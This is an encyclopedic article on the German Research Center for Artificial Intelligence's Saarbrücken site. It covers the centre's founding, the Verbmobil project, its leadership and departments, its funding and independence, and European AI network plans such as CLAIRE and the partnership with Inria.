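# DFKI Saarbrücken: the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in Saarland

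## How DFKI was founded and what its Saarbrücken site researches

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (Deutsches Forschungszentrum für Künstliche Intelligenz, or DFKI) is a non-profit company that researches artificial intelligence, partly with public money and partly under contract to industry. It started in 1988 in Kaiserslautern and Saarbrücken, in the south-west of West Germany. It now also has sites in Bremen, Lower Saxony and Darmstadt, laboratories in Berlin and Lübeck, and a branch office in Trier. Kaiserslautern is the registered seat, but the present chief executive works in Saarbrücken, as did the man who ran the company for most of its history.

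DFKI's *Company Profile* lists about 960 researchers and administrators, 600 graduate students, and more than 560 projects in 29 research departments. These figures cover the whole company, not just Saarbrücken. A research department is DFKI's basic scientific unit, and its head is usually a professor who also holds a university chair. Older DFKI texts give other totals. For example, DFKI's 2021 tribute to its co-founder Jörg Siekmann on his 80th birthday gives 1,250 employees. The difference may be due more to who counts as staff than to a fall in numbers.

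### From expert systems to a research company

In *Geschichten der Künstlichen Intelligenz in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, a collection on the early decades of artificial intelligence in West Germany, the historian Rudolf Seising (2023) traces the field's beginnings to people from several disciplines. They included a physicist who worked on image sequences, a mathematician who wrote programs to prove theorems, and linguists who wanted computers to process German. Colleagues at West German universities long rejected the subject, but it later became a recognised part of computer science and then a high-technology field with strong state funding.

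Expert systems did the most to change the mood in the 1980s. These programs store a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules ("if the pressure is low and the pump is running, suspect a leak") and chain them together to reach a diagnosis or a recommendation. American researchers had developed the technique in the 1970s, and it looked like something a company could sell. Foreign competition was also a worry. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a state programme to develop computers that would reason with knowledge, and Western governments responded with their own programmes.

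In 1987, while DFKI was still in preparation, professors Michael Richter, Jörg Siekmann and Wolfgang Wahlster wrote its scientific programme. They aimed to create "intelligent specialist systems" that could do more than the expert systems of the day. In the passage that DFKI quotes, they say the help such a system gives should rest on both specialised knowledge in a narrow field and "a certain 'everyday intelligence.'" The second requirement was much harder to meet. A rule-based program for pump faults does not include the facts that pumps stand in buildings or that an engineer who asks the same question twice has probably not understood the answer. Someone would have to write down every such fact, and the list has no obvious end. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, DFKI still called common sense the dominant challenge for the field.

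DFKI probably started with two sites in two states more because of the people involved than for scientific reasons. Richter and Siekmann held chairs at Kaiserslautern, in Rhineland-Palatinate, and Wahlster held one at Saarbrücken, in Saarland. Their universities already worked with each other and with Karlsruhe in a large research programme on knowledge-based systems. Having two sites let all three professors stay where they were and gave both state governments a reason to support the centre.

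DFKI began work on 4 July 1988. Siekmann, a mathematician, was its fifth employee and later led a department for deduction and multiagent systems for 20 years. DFKI names three founding directors, though press releases tend to call Wahlster "DFKI's founding director".

Most of this history comes from people who took part in it. Seising and Piel (2024), in *IGGI*, the final report of a research project at the Deutsches Museum in Munich, found only a few survey articles by participants and one sociological dissertation on the development of AI in Germany. Their own project was not wholly independent either, since the federal research ministry, which also funds DFKI, paid for it, and Wahlster and Siekmann supported the application. This is a reason to treat the founders' accounts of their own foresight with some care, but not to doubt the dates or the text of the programme.

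### Verbmobil

Verbmobil, the best-known project of DFKI's first decades, tested the 1987 programme in practice. The research ministry funded it from 1993 to 2000 to develop a system that could interpret between two people who did not share a language. DFKI coordinated a large group of universities and companies, with Wahlster as scientific head. The final system translated between German, English and Japanese for a few kinds of business conversation, such as making appointments and planning a trip, with a German vocabulary of about 10,000 words.

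Speech of that sort is untidy. People hesitate, break off, and correct themselves halfway through a date. Verbmobil dealt with this in stages:

- A speech recogniser turned the sound into a network of possible words, with a score for each, so that later stages could still overrule its first guess.
- A prosody module used pitch, stress and pauses to find where one phrase ended and the next began, and to tell a question from a statement. Another module removed hesitations and false starts.
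- Several translation engines then worked on the same utterance in parallel. One carried out a full grammatical and semantic analysis. Another reduced the utterance to its purpose, for example "proposes a date", plus the details. A third looked for similar sentences in a store of examples, and a statistical engine relied on probabilities it had learned from translated dialogues.
- A selection module compared the candidates, put together the most promising pieces, and passed the result to a speech synthesiser.

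*Verbmobil: Foundations of Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2000), which Wahlster edited at the end of the project, reported approximately correct translations in about 80 percent of cases. Users completed about 90 percent of the tasks in their test dialogues. The second figure can be higher because two people can still agree on a meeting time when some sentences are translated badly.

*The Alignment Template Approach to Statistical Machine Translation* (2004), by Franz Josef Och and Hermann Ney of RWTH Aachen University, compares the engines individually, which is more telling. The test used some 9,000 dialogue turns and a speech recogniser that got about a quarter of the words wrong. The engine with the full semantic analysis mistranslated 62 percent of sentences, the one that worked from the purpose of an utterance 60 percent, the example-based one 52 percent and the statistical one 29 percent.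 Och and Ney had built the statistical engine themselves, so they were not neutral, but bias is unlikely to explain such a large margin.

DFKI's founders had started from explicit knowledge, but in this project, which DFKI coordinated, learning from data clearly worked better. Och later led the machine translation group at Google. In 2001, Wahlster received the German Future Prize, the federal president's award for technology and innovation. DFKI's next large dialogue project, SmartKom, added gestures and facial expressions to speech, and researchers in Saarbrücken still study that combination.

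### Who runs DFKI and who runs the site

Wahlster chaired DFKI's management from 1997 to early 2019, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Wolfgang Wahlster receives the Konrad Zuse Medal*, though DFKI has also given 1996 as the start. He published on spoken dialogue systems as early as 1975 and supervised 77 doctoral dissertations. Outside DFKI, he helped start Industrie 4.0, the German programme for networked factories, and sat on the federal government's Data Ethics Commission. In 2025, the German Informatics Society awarded him the Konrad Zuse Medal, the highest honour for computer science in the German-speaking countries. He remains an adviser to DFKI.

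Jana Koehler succeeded him but held the post for only some months in 2019. The supervisory board then appointed Antonio Krüger, and Koehler moved to a new research area on algorithmic business and production, as idw, a German science news service, reported at the time. Krüger has chaired the management since November 2019. He studied computer science and economics at Saarland University, took his doctorate there in 1999 and has held a chair there since 2009. He also co-founded Eyeled, a Saarbrücken technology company, and served on the German parliament's study commission on AI.

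Krüger, the chief executive, and the site director hold separate posts, though both work in Saarbrücken and lead departments there. Krüger is one of two managing directors, who run the whole company and can legally bind it. The other, Helmut Ditzer, is responsible for all financial and business matters, including controlling project budgets and planning resources.

Philipp Slusallek is executive director of the Saarbrücken site. DFKI defines this role as representing the site's interests inside and outside the company and sitting on the executive board. Saarbrücken is not a separate company, and Slusallek does not run DFKI. He holds a chair in computer graphics at Saarland University and received the 2023 Gold Medal from Eurographics, the European association for computer graphics. The heads of research departments sit on the management board, so scientists have a direct part in running the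 company.

### Seven departments on a shared campus

DFKI's building stands on the Saarland Informatics Campus, the computer science quarter of Saarland University. Its neighbours include the Max Planck Institutes for Informatics and for Software Systems, and CISPA, a national research centre for information security. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (Foundations and Application)* lists 24 professors in the field, including emeriti, and gives a DFKI post for six of the 24. A good deal of AI research in Saarbrücken takes place on the campus but outside DFKI.

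DFKI (2019) listed five research departments in Saarbrücken. There are now seven.

| Department | Head | Change since the 2019 list |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Assistants | Antonio Krüger | None |
| Agents and Simulated Reality | Philipp Slusallek | None |
| Multilinguality and Language Technology | Simon Ostermann (acting) | Josef van Genabith led it in 2019 |
| Institute for Information Systems | Peter Loos | None |
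| Smart Service Engineering | Wolfgang Maaß | None |
| Neuro-Mechanistic Modeling | Verena Wolf | Started in January 2023 |
| AI for Physical Systems | Roland Aydin | New; Aydin's chair began in April 2026 |

Aydin is missing from DFKI's *Managing Directors & Management Board*, which otherwise agrees with this table. Koehler's area no longer appears there either.

Much of the newer work builds on what DFKI calls hybrid or neuro-explicit AI. Researchers combine a neural network, which learns patterns from data, with knowledge that someone has written down as equations, rules or logic. In a sense, this revives the founders' interest in explicit knowledge.

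Slusallek's department, Agents and Simulated Reality, studies how people can come to rely on an AI system in critical uses. Its researchers use simulations to produce synthetic training data, which lets them control what a system learns from. They also add plausibility checks and symbolic models to the learned part. The department has a laboratory that tests the security of IT products against the Common Criteria, an international standard. The Federal Office for Information Security then decides whether to certify the product. On its *Agents and Simulated Reality* page, DFKI says it aims to develop a new generation of systems that "guarantee functionality" and perform better as a result, though after Verbmobil one would want to see this measured.

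Hybrid methods have a stronger case where data are scarce, which is where Wolf's department, Neuro-Mechanistic Modeling, works. A mechanistic model describes how something functions, for example with equations for how a drug spreads through the body. Such models are easy to interpret, but their designers have to simplify heavily. Neural networks can capture more complicated patterns but need far more examples. Wolf's group combines the two, so that the equations supply part of what the network would otherwise have to learn. According to DFKI's *Neuro-Mechanistic Modeling* page, this suits the life sciences, where researchers usually have moderate amounts of data. The department also has a group on causal models and one on machine ethics, which studies how to trade off aims such as fairness and accuracy when people disagree about the right criterion.

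AI for Physical Systems applies a similar division of labour to simulation and control. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, breaks a problem into parts and plans how to solve them. Specialised neural networks, built around physical laws and boundary conditions, then do the calculations. Aydin studied computer science and medicine. His chair links DFKI with Saarland University's materials scientists, according to the university's *New Professor of Data-Driven Simulation and Analysis in Materials Science* (2026).

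Krüger's own department, Cognitive Assistants, studies how people can interact with machines by combining speech, gesture, facial expression and touch. Its researchers build explicit models of the user, the task and the process, and use them to decide what help a person needs in a given situation. One current project, MoReEye, analyses videos of surgery and drafts the surgeon's report.

In the Multilinguality and Language Technology department, three groups work on machine translation, including translation into sign language, on systems that answer questions and extract information from text, and on robots that hold conversations. A fourth group is looking for smaller and more transparent language models, because nobody can say exactly where a large model stores a piece of knowledge, and adding more data and parameters does little for languages with few texts. The group produced GrEmLIn,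 a collection of word representations for 87 languages with few or moderate digital resources. GrEmLIn adds information from a multilingual knowledge graph to an older method that takes little compute. DFKI's *Sprachtechnologie und Multilingualität* page reports that it outperforms a larger modern model on word similarity but does slightly worse on tasks such as sentiment analysis. In October 2026 the department began SAgA, a three-year project on AI agents that are safe by design.

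The last two departments are closer to business. The Institute for Information Systems studies how AI can improve organisations' processes. Its researchers use deep learning, methods that explain a model's output, and process mining, which reconstructs how work moves through a company from computer records. Their projects include a digital assistant for auditors who check bookkeeping entries. A competence centre studies AI in tax advice. Peter Fettke, the deputy head and a professor in Saarbrücken, has a group of 30 people.

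Maaß's department, Smart Service Engineering, studies how data and AI can support people's health and independence, and how companies can earn money from them without wasting energy. It designs AI systems together with the business around them. DFKI's *Smart Service Engineering* page lists personalised systems and sustainable infrastructure among the department's subjects.

### Training data for languages with few texts

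To teach a program to sort messages by topic, a developer needs many examples that people have already labelled, but few exist for Welsh or Telugu. In a recent study from the language department, Tatiana Anikina, a researcher in Saarbrücken, and colleagues from Brno and Bratislava asked whether a large language model could write the missing examples. *How AI orients to the real world*, a 2026 issue of DFKI's magazine, describes the study.

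The team tested four open-source language models of different sizes, including members of the Llama and Gemma families, in eleven languages. These included English and German, which have plenty of data, and languages with a smaller digital presence, such as Azerbaijani, Slovenian, Romanian, Welsh and Telugu. The models wrote training examples for three tasks: recognising what a user wants, sorting texts by topic, and telling positive opinions from negative ones. The researchers then trained new models on these synthetic examples and compared them with models trained on real, human-labelled data. This comparison is a sensible test because synthetic sentences can look fluent and still be poor training data.

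The researchers got the best results by showing the language model some examples in the target language, then having it review its own output and discard faulty items. This method closed part of the gap between smaller and larger models, which matters to university groups and small firms that cannot afford the largest ones. At recognising what a user wants, programs trained on synthetic data came close to those trained on human-labelled data.

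DFKI's article gives no scores, so readers need the research paper to learn how close the results were. The article does report that results varied by language and task, and that large gaps remain for the most poorly represented languages. A plausible reason is that the same model generates and checks the Telugu examples, so if it is weak in Telugu, it will miss many of its own mistakes. For such languages, the few examples that people have written and labelled by hand are still hard to replace.

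## Who pays for DFKI, and whether the money limits its independence

DFKI has to apply for or earn almost all the money for this research. Its accounts cover DFKI as a whole, and Saarland's annual grant is one of the few sums that clearly belong to the Saarbrücken site.

### Shareholders and boards

DFKI's capital is divided into 40 equal shares with a nominal value of €52,000 each, slightly less than the company spent on an average full-time post in 2021. According to its audited accounts for that year, *Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2021 bis zum 31.12.2021* (2023), 33 outside shareholders held one share each and DFKI held the other seven. Twenty-nine of the 33 were companies, including SAP, BMW, Bosch, Google, Microsoft and Intel. The rest were three universities, including Saarland University, and the Fraunhofer Society, a large German applied research organisation. No single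 company can outvote the others, but the companies together have a clear majority.

The federal government and the states where DFKI has sites own no shares in it but may send members to its supervisory board. The board appoints and oversees the managing directors, examines the annual accounts and decides whether a laboratory becomes a permanent site. DFKI currently lists 38 board members: 27 from companies, six from ministries, four from universities and one from Fraunhofer. Companies hold about 70 percent of the seats, although industry brought in a tenth of DFKI's business in 2021.

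In November 2025 the board elected Oscar-Werner Reif, head of corporate research at the laboratory supplier Sartorius, as its chair. An official from Rhineland-Palatinate's science ministry became deputy chair. According to DFKI (2025), Sartorius has also had an AI lab at DFKI in Kaiserslautern since 2019 and uses what the lab develops to improve its own products.

The scientific advisory board is a separate body of at least seven outside experts. Professors from Ulm, Duke University and Trinity College Dublin joined in 2021. The board examines the progress and results of state-funded projects twice a year. DFKI's description of this review does not mention contract research for firms.

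A firm that owns a share in DFKI gets a seat on the supervisory board and regular contact with researchers, some of whom it may later hire. DFKI counts the move of its staff to industrial partners as a form of technology transfer. Shareholders should not expect a dividend, since DFKI is a non-profit company and put its whole 2021 profit into reserves. They pay for the research they commission, on the same terms as outsiders according to the 2021 accounts, and DFKI says it shares the results of publicly funded work without favouring anyone. For a large company, knowing early what DFKI is working on and who is good at it is probably worth more than the share itself.

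### How a project gets its money

Most projects begin with a public call for proposals. DFKI's researchers apply alone or with universities and firms, and the ministry or the European Commission awards a grant for that one project. DFKI then pays the salaries from its own funds and submits a statement of costs every quarter. The federal government reimburses it afterwards, so DFKI needs enough cash to cover the costs until then.

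Many grants cover only part of a project's cost, and DFKI has to find the rest. In 2021 it put €8.8 million of its reserves into such projects. Contracts with firms help cover the shortfall, because DFKI can charge more than the work costs. According to an unaudited breakdown in the 2021 accounts, DFKI's publicly funded work lost about €2.4 million that year, while contract research earned a surplus of about €3.1 million on a much smaller volume of work.

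This arrangement makes industry more important than its share of income suggests. If firms stopped ordering research, DFKI would lose the contracts and also struggle to pay its part of public projects. The managing directors reported this difficulty when industrial orders fell during the pandemic.

### Grants and accounts for 2025

DFKI must disclose its public grants in the German parliament's register of interest groups, which gives each sum as a range of €10,000. The June 2026 entry, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists 22 grants above €10,000 for 2025, totaling between €70.92 and €71.14 million. The January 2026 entry, also published as Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists 24 grants for 2024, totaling between €73.33 and €73.57 million. The table uses the lower end of each range and covers the whole company.

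| Funder | 2024 (€ million) | 2025 (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal research ministry (BMFTR, formerly BMBF) | 26.75 | 25.52 |
| Federal economics ministry | 13.64 | 9.06 |
| European Commission | 9.84 | 8.61 |
| Lower Saxony | 4.11 | 5.43 |
| Saarland | 1.16 | 3.23 |
| Rhineland-Palatinate | 1.24 | 3.08 |
| Bremen, Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein | 6.69 | 6.04 |
| All others | 9.90 | 9.95 |
| Total | 73.33 | 70.92 |

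The total hardly changed from the year before, but the economics ministry paid about €4.6 million less and the six states together paid about €4.6 million more.

Saarland's grant for Saarbrücken almost tripled. Neither entry includes a reason for the increase, and both describe the money identically as a grant for AI research at the site, based on a project application. Rhineland-Palatinate's grant for Kaiserslautern rose by nearly as much in the same year. A common cause, perhaps a joint agreement between the governments or payments delayed from 2024 into 2025, therefore seems more likely than a decision about Saarbrücken alone.

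Even after the increase, Saarland pays for only a small part of the site. At the end of 2021, 27.8 percent of DFKI's staff worked in Saarbrücken. If that share still holds and costs are proportional to staff numbers, the site accounts for about €26 million of DFKI's work a year, and the state's grant covers roughly an eighth of that. The grant figures don't include some staff, space and infrastructure that the states provide free of charge.

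DFKI's *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025* puts total output, the value of the work done during the year, at €93.8 million, down from €96.2 million in 2024. Output is a better measure than revenue, which rose from €88.2 million to €119.6 million, because DFKI books much of its revenue only when a project ends. Staff cost €72.1 million, about three quarters of output. The surplus was €47,576, after a loss of about €331,000 the year before. Cash fell from €13.9 million to €6.4 million, or about one month of staff costs, which is not much for a company that has to pay salaries before the government reimburses it.

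The 2025 accounts do not separate public from industrial income. The €23 million left after subtracting grants from total output can't be treated as industry income, because output measures the value of work done, which is a different kind of figure from grants, and can also include such things as EU money that DFKI passes on to its partners. According to the 2021 accounts, industry brought in €7.5 million that year, or 9.9 percent of order volume, down from €8.9 million, or 13.8 percent, in 2020. DFKI blamed the pandemic, so the normal share may well be higher.

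Gifts are a small part of DFKI's funding. Intel gave about €0.33 million in 2025 for basic research in AI. In 2024 Intel gave about €0.29 million and Google about €0.25 million for the same purpose.

### Does DFKI really have no base funding?

DFKI defends its model on the grounds that it has to compete for funding. It says in its Lobbyregister entry that it has no institutional base funding, meaning a regular public grant to run the institute. Its existence and growth depend on winning projects, on how evaluators rate its research and on transfer to industry. A department that produces nothing useful should therefore run out of money sooner than one with a guaranteed budget. DFKI calls its structure a blueprint for application-inspired research.

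This argument has some merit. DFKI has to persuade many funders as well as its scientific advisory board. More than 160 of its staff have become professors in Germany and abroad, and the universities that appointed them had little reason to do DFKI a favour. But winning a grant depends partly on quality and partly on how well the proposal fits what the ministry wanted to fund.

The claim about base funding is also less absolute than it sounds. In October 2021 the research ministry and seven states signed a memorandum that offered the prospect of €11 million a year from the ministry and another €11 million from the states together, provided DFKI regularly received positive evaluations. An international commission appointed by the ministry then assessed DFKI's work of the previous seven years. Karger (2022) reported for DFKI in *Successful evaluation* that the ministry would provide up to €11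 million a year for the next seven years, bringing combined federal and state contributions to as much as €22 million a year.

Legally this may still be project money, since the states' grants continue to depend on applications, and DFKI is right that it has no permanent guarantee. But DFKI can now plan with this sum for seven years instead of from one funding call to the next, so in practice the money does much of what base funding does. If the governments pay it in full, it is equal to almost a quarter of DFKI's output in 2025.

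The obvious comparison is with Germany's university AI competence centres. The federal government counts six national centres: DFKI and five based at universities in Berlin, Munich, Tübingen, Dortmund/Bonn and Dresden/Leipzig. The federal and state governments have funded these five permanently since 2022. The Berlin centre, BIFOLD, grew out of two earlier centres, one of which the research ministry had funded since 2014. According to idw's *Die Kompetenzzentren im Überblick*, BIFOLD belongs to the Technical University of Berlin and has more than 70 scientists, who do basic research, teach and have partners in industry.

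Permanent funding lets a centre keep a good team together and work on questions that no funding call covers. It may also keep a weak group going for longer. The university centres have no corporate shareholders, but they depend on the same federal ministry as DFKI, so permanent funding does not free them from political priorities. DFKI's managing directors listed the new centres as competitors in the 2021 accounts, but added that they had seen hardly any concrete cases of competition and that the memorandum had reduced the risk to moderate.

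### The argument over independence

Much of the criticism of DFKI's model applies to project funding in general. Projects end, and researchers on fixed-term posts have to look for their next contract when they should be finishing their work. The #IchBinHanna campaign, which the academics Amrei Bahr, Kristin Eichhorn and Sebastian Kubon started in 2021, attacked the spread of such posts across German research, not at DFKI in particular.

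The federal audit office has had a more direct effect. In May 2017 it reported on how the research ministry awarded its grants. The issue for DFKI was a rule that organisations that depend on federal grants may not pay their staff more than comparable public employees. The research ministry and then the economics ministry froze funding for DFKI. Early in 2018 they provisionally lifted the freeze and gave DFKI until November to prove that it complied with the rule.

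DFKI responded by comparing every employee's contract and post with public-sector pay. The research ministry later accepted the method and found that DFKI was keeping to the rule. But DFKI had put off adjustments to its pay agreement in 2018 and 2019, which it said made it much harder to keep good people. Ministerrat Rheinland-Pfalz (2020), a paper for that state's cabinet, explains that the rule applies to DFKI because it belongs to none of the large German research organisations, which a special law exempts. DFKI has asked for the same exemption.

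This episode shows that two ministries have more power over DFKI than any shareholder with one vote in 33, though it had nothing to do with research results. The research ministry is DFKI's largest funder, supervises it for the federal government, sends a member to its board and appointed the commission that evaluated it. The ministries' influence is probably a bigger concern for DFKI's independence than that of the companies.

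Public funders can influence what DFKI researches through the topics they choose for their calls for proposals. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, for example, DFKI's managing directors expected AI research to shift towards topics of military relevance. In the 2021 accounts, they say DFKI itself wants to help shape funding programmes, and that its researchers' networks secure influence on technology policy and therefore the company's success. It is sensible for a ministry to ask experts what to fund, but this can create a conflict of interest when the same experts then apply for the money.

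The difficulty with firms is that one company can be DFKI's shareholder, overseer, client and donor at once. Google is the clearest case. It has held a share since 2015, has a seat on the board and regularly orders research from DFKI. In 2024 it also funded four projects, according to DFKI's announcement *AI for the Cloud* (Gob, 2024). One tests how DFKI could extend its computing cluster into the cloud when demand is too high. Another, called "Sovereign Cloud", connects large language models to DFKI's websites.

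DFKI says that it is free to use Google's money as it sees fit, that it carries out the research independently and that the results should appear as scientific papers. This reasonably answers the fear that a sponsor will change the conclusions, but not the concern that it will influence which questions are studied. A cloud provider benefits when a research centre learns to use more cloud computing, even if the resulting paper is accurate.

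The supervisory board has also had a conflict of interest, over construction work, not research. In 2021 DFKI was investigating suspected violations by a former executive in connection with that work. The case involved a company partly owned by VSE, an energy firm and DFKI shareholder. The chair of the supervisory board sat on VSE's executive board, so he stayed out of the discussions and his deputy, a Saarland official, led them. The accounts describe suspicions, not court findings. The board handled the conflict in the normal way, but such conflicts will keep arising at a company with so many owners who are also business partners.

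The accounts and press releases show no sign that a funder changed a scientific result, but such documents would be unlikely to record it. Studies in which DFKI assesses a shareholder's product would be better evidence. If they were consistently more favourable than independent studies of the same product, that would suggest bias. Researchers have made this kind of comparison for drug trials. Contracts that let a client delay or block publication would be more direct evidence, especially if unfavourable results then went unpublished.

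Influence on research topics would be easier to measure. One could compare what a department publishes before and after a firm or ministry starts funding it, and check the change against similar university groups over the same years. For Saarbrücken, this would require the income of each of the seven departments by source, which the annual accounts do not give. If DFKI published those figures, along with what each shareholder pays it for research, outsiders could check much of its case for its independence.

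## Slusallek's plan for a European AI ecosystem and the alternatives to it

Grants of this kind pay for one project at a time, but Philipp Slusallek, who directs the Saarbrücken site, has argued since 2018 that Europe needs a network of AI laboratories with shared computers, common goals and close ties to industry.

### Where the plan came from

The plan builds on Slusallek's own research. Self-driving cars have to cope with events such as a child running into the road, but these are too rare for developers to record enough of them. In his 2018 talk *Artificial Intelligence & Digital Reality*, Slusallek proposed simulating them instead. A good simulation needs models of streets, weather, traffic and pedestrian movement, and hardly any group is expert in all of these. He therefore wanted each academic partner to work on one partial model, while car makers supplied real data, tested the results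 and used them in development.

He thought AI as a whole had the same problem, with many promising results that were "largely islands". He wanted to learn from the Human Genome Project and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of mostly European states runs together.

In the same year he wrote a public appeal, *A European Vision for AI*, with Holger Hoos, then at Leiden University, and Morten Irgens of Oslo Metropolitan University. They argued that Europe had excellent researchers but invested far less than its competitors and was losing talent to them. They called for a Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, or CLAIRE, which they described as a distributed "CERN for AI". It would include all of Europe and every branch of the field, from machine learning to logic and robotics.

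Laboratories would join a network and agree on the main research questions, and some would act as centres of excellence for their region. A new central hub would provide facilities that members could not afford alone. CLAIRE wanted the hub to have a "Google-scale" computing centre, robotics laboratories and test sites for self-driving vehicles.

The hub would have no permanent scientists. Researchers would visit temporarily, much as they do at Dagstuhl, the computer science meeting centre in northern Saarland. This was a sensible answer to the fear that a central institute would take the best people from other institutions. But the only permanent staff would have been programmers and technicians, which would have made it awkward to develop a large AI system over several years.

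CLAIRE expected to need roughly €10 billion, about ten times the budget of a ten-year EU "flagship" research programme. The EU, national governments and industry would share the cost. Researchers with a strong record would get much of their money without writing long proposals, which would have reduced paperwork for good groups but also favoured established laboratories, including those of the people who made the appeal.

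### What CLAIRE achieved

Nobody built the hub. Slusallek had also hoped for a flagship called Humane AI, at €100 million a year for ten years, but the European Commission dropped plans for new flagships in 2019. CLAIRE (2021) put its own funding for 2018 to 2021 at €2.73 million, mostly in donated working hours. That is less than a thousandth of the roughly €10 billion it had asked for.

CLAIRE attracted supporters much more easily than money. Within nine months of its launch, it had the support of more than 250 research groups and institutes, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Major steps towards realising a bold vision for European Excellence in AI* (2019). The confederation now has more than 500 member institutions. Yet CAIRNE's *Projects & Collaborations* explains that the confederation joins only a few EU projects because its resources are limited. Membership is probably a better measure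 of goodwill than of what laboratories would give up for a common plan.

CLAIRE changed its acronym to CAIRNE on 1 October 2024, according to L3S, a member institute in Hanover. CAIRNE says it made the change because it had learned that "CLAIRE" was already a trademark.

The phrase "CERN for AI" has had more success than the organisation it describes. In February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she had launched the idea. A year later, Hoos and Irgens replied in *The European Commission is playing with words* that the Commission's supercomputers and research calls bore little resemblance to CERN. They want a treaty between states, stable public funding, independence from industry and one physical centre. Scientists would still come to the centre for a time and then return home.

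In a new article that Slusallek did not sign, CLAIRE's other two founders accept much of the case against a loose federation. In 2018, all three wanted a more distributed structure than CERN's and expected industry to contribute money.

The Commission's RAISE programme, a virtual institute for AI in science, is in some ways closer to the original proposal. It connects existing teams and computers across Europe and has €107 million, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. But it has no central hub, and Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* warns that projects might not start until 2028 or 2029, because most of the money has to go through ordinary EU funding calls.

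### The partnership with Inria

Slusallek has made more visible progress with a single partner, Inria, France's national institute for digital science. Inria, which had about 3,500 researchers and engineers at the time, signed a memorandum with DFKI on 22 January 2020. The two agreed to work together on subjects such as factory automation, computing infrastructure and cybersecurity, and to support CLAIRE. Slusallek coordinates the partnership for DFKI.

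DFKI lists nine joint projects. In one, ENGAGE, researchers work on computing systems that can generate training data by simulation while a neural network is learning. This is close to Slusallek's earlier work on driving. The German research ministry funds the project, according to DFKI's *The Faster Way to a New Neural Network* (2022). In another, NEARBY, researchers aim to develop brain-computer interfaces that work outside a laboratory. Users of current devices often have to recalibrate them and wear electrodes with gel, so the team is collecting recordings over long periods to learn why the signals vary.

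These are normal research projects of manageable size. They show that mixed French and German teams can work together, but not that the two institutes can pool their budgets or give up some of their own priorities, as a larger plan would require.

On 18 June 2026 DFKI and Inria agreed to go further and set up a French-German Center on Artificial Intelligence. They signed the agreement at Vivatech, a technology fair in Paris, in front of both countries' research ministers. The two countries had used the fair a day earlier to call for more European independence in AI, according to Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026).

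The core of the Center is a "Project Factory", which is supposed to turn joint research into prototypes and software. French and German companies will have direct access to projects in industry, health and mobility. Universities, other AI centres and public bodies can join too, including some from outside the two countries. The Center will also run exchanges and summer schools and have a policy think tank.

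DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026) calls the structure permanent but gives no budget and names no single seat. DFKI and Inria planned to open offices at their own sites in both countries from July 2026 and to start the first programmes late in the year. Deutschlandfunk's *Deutschland und Frankreich planen gemeinsames KI-Zentrum* (2026) also expected them to build up the Center by the end of the year. In early December there seemed to be no public announcement of a budget or a first programme, though a few weeks remained in the timetable. The joint projects that DFKI and Inria displayed at Vivatech were under way before they signed.

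Saarland's role is similarly vague. David Lindemann, head of the state chancellery, attended the signing with Slusallek, and Saarland University (2026) reported that the Center should benefit the state and make Europe less dependent on large technology companies. Neither is a promise of money or jobs for Saarbrücken. Slusallek's position as coordinator gives Saarbrücken a good claim to some of the work, but Inria and DFKI have several other sites that also have claims.

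The Center has possible partners nearby. In November 2025 DFKI hosted the five German university AI centres in Saarbrücken, and French centres joined their annual meeting for the first time, according to DFKI's *German and French AI competence centres strengthen European AI sovereignty* (2025). A commitment of staff and money from those centres to the Project Factory would be much better evidence of a working federation than another memorandum.

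### Southwest X and Soofi

The ecosystem Slusallek envisions also needs companies that use the research. DFKI is a partner in Southwest X, a start-up programme for Saarland, Rhineland-Palatinate and neighbouring regions. In July 2025, Southwest X was one of ten winners of a competition run by the federal economics ministry. DFKI's job is to find promising technical ideas early and help founders develop them. Slusallek also hopes to use the link with Inria to introduce German start-ups to French markets and French start-ups to German ones.

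The partners want around 1,500 technology start-ups with 20,000 jobs within ten years. DFKI's *Success in the EXIST flagship competition Startup Factories* (2025) puts the budget for the first five years at just over €20 million, almost half of it from the federal government. If the start-ups were spread evenly over the ten years, there would be 150 a year, with about €27,000 for each. That can pay for advice and training, but founders will have to find nearly all their capital elsewhere.

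DFKI produced only a little over 80 spin-offs in its first 30 years, though comparing it with the target is not quite fair, because the target covers a large region and many partners. The number of start-ups is a poor measure of success, because the partners could reach the target with many tiny firms that would have existed anyway. Outside investment and jobs after five years would be better measures.

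DFKI also takes part in Soofi, a German project to develop open language models. In July 2026 DFKI in Saarbrücken announced that the Soofi chatbot would go online within weeks, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Deutscher KI-Chatbot "Soofi" soll bald an den Start gehen* (2026). But the German AI Association, which represents AI companies, leads the project's consortium. It is less clear how much of the development took place in Saarbrücken.

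T-Systems' *Europe's AI sovereignty is being decided now* describes the first model, Soofi S, as having about 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Its "mixture of experts" design uses only some parts of the network for each piece of text, so it costs less to run. The developers planned to train it in Munich on computers belonging to Deutsche Telekom, T-Systems' parent company, and to follow it with larger models.

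A company or government office could run a model of this size on its own machines and adapt it, which is useful if it does not want to send data abroad. But the largest open models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Soofi S is therefore evidence that German laboratories and firms can cooperate on a practical model, but not much evidence that they could build a leading one.

### A smaller network of stronger groups

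ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, grew out of an open letter that machine learning researchers published shortly before the CLAIRE appeal. CAIRNE acknowledges it as an inspiration. The main difference is that ELLIS concentrates on machine learning and chooses its members for their scientific record, while CLAIRE wanted to cover all of AI and strengthen groups that were not yet among the best.

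There is a good case for being selective. Machine learning has produced most of the large recent advances. A young researcher with an offer from California is more likely to stay for a few outstanding colleagues than for a network with hundreds of members. Broad European programmes also tend to give every country something, even when one group could make better use of all the money.

The Tübingen AI Center is a local version of this approach. The University of Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems run it together, and it is one of the five university centres with permanent public funding.

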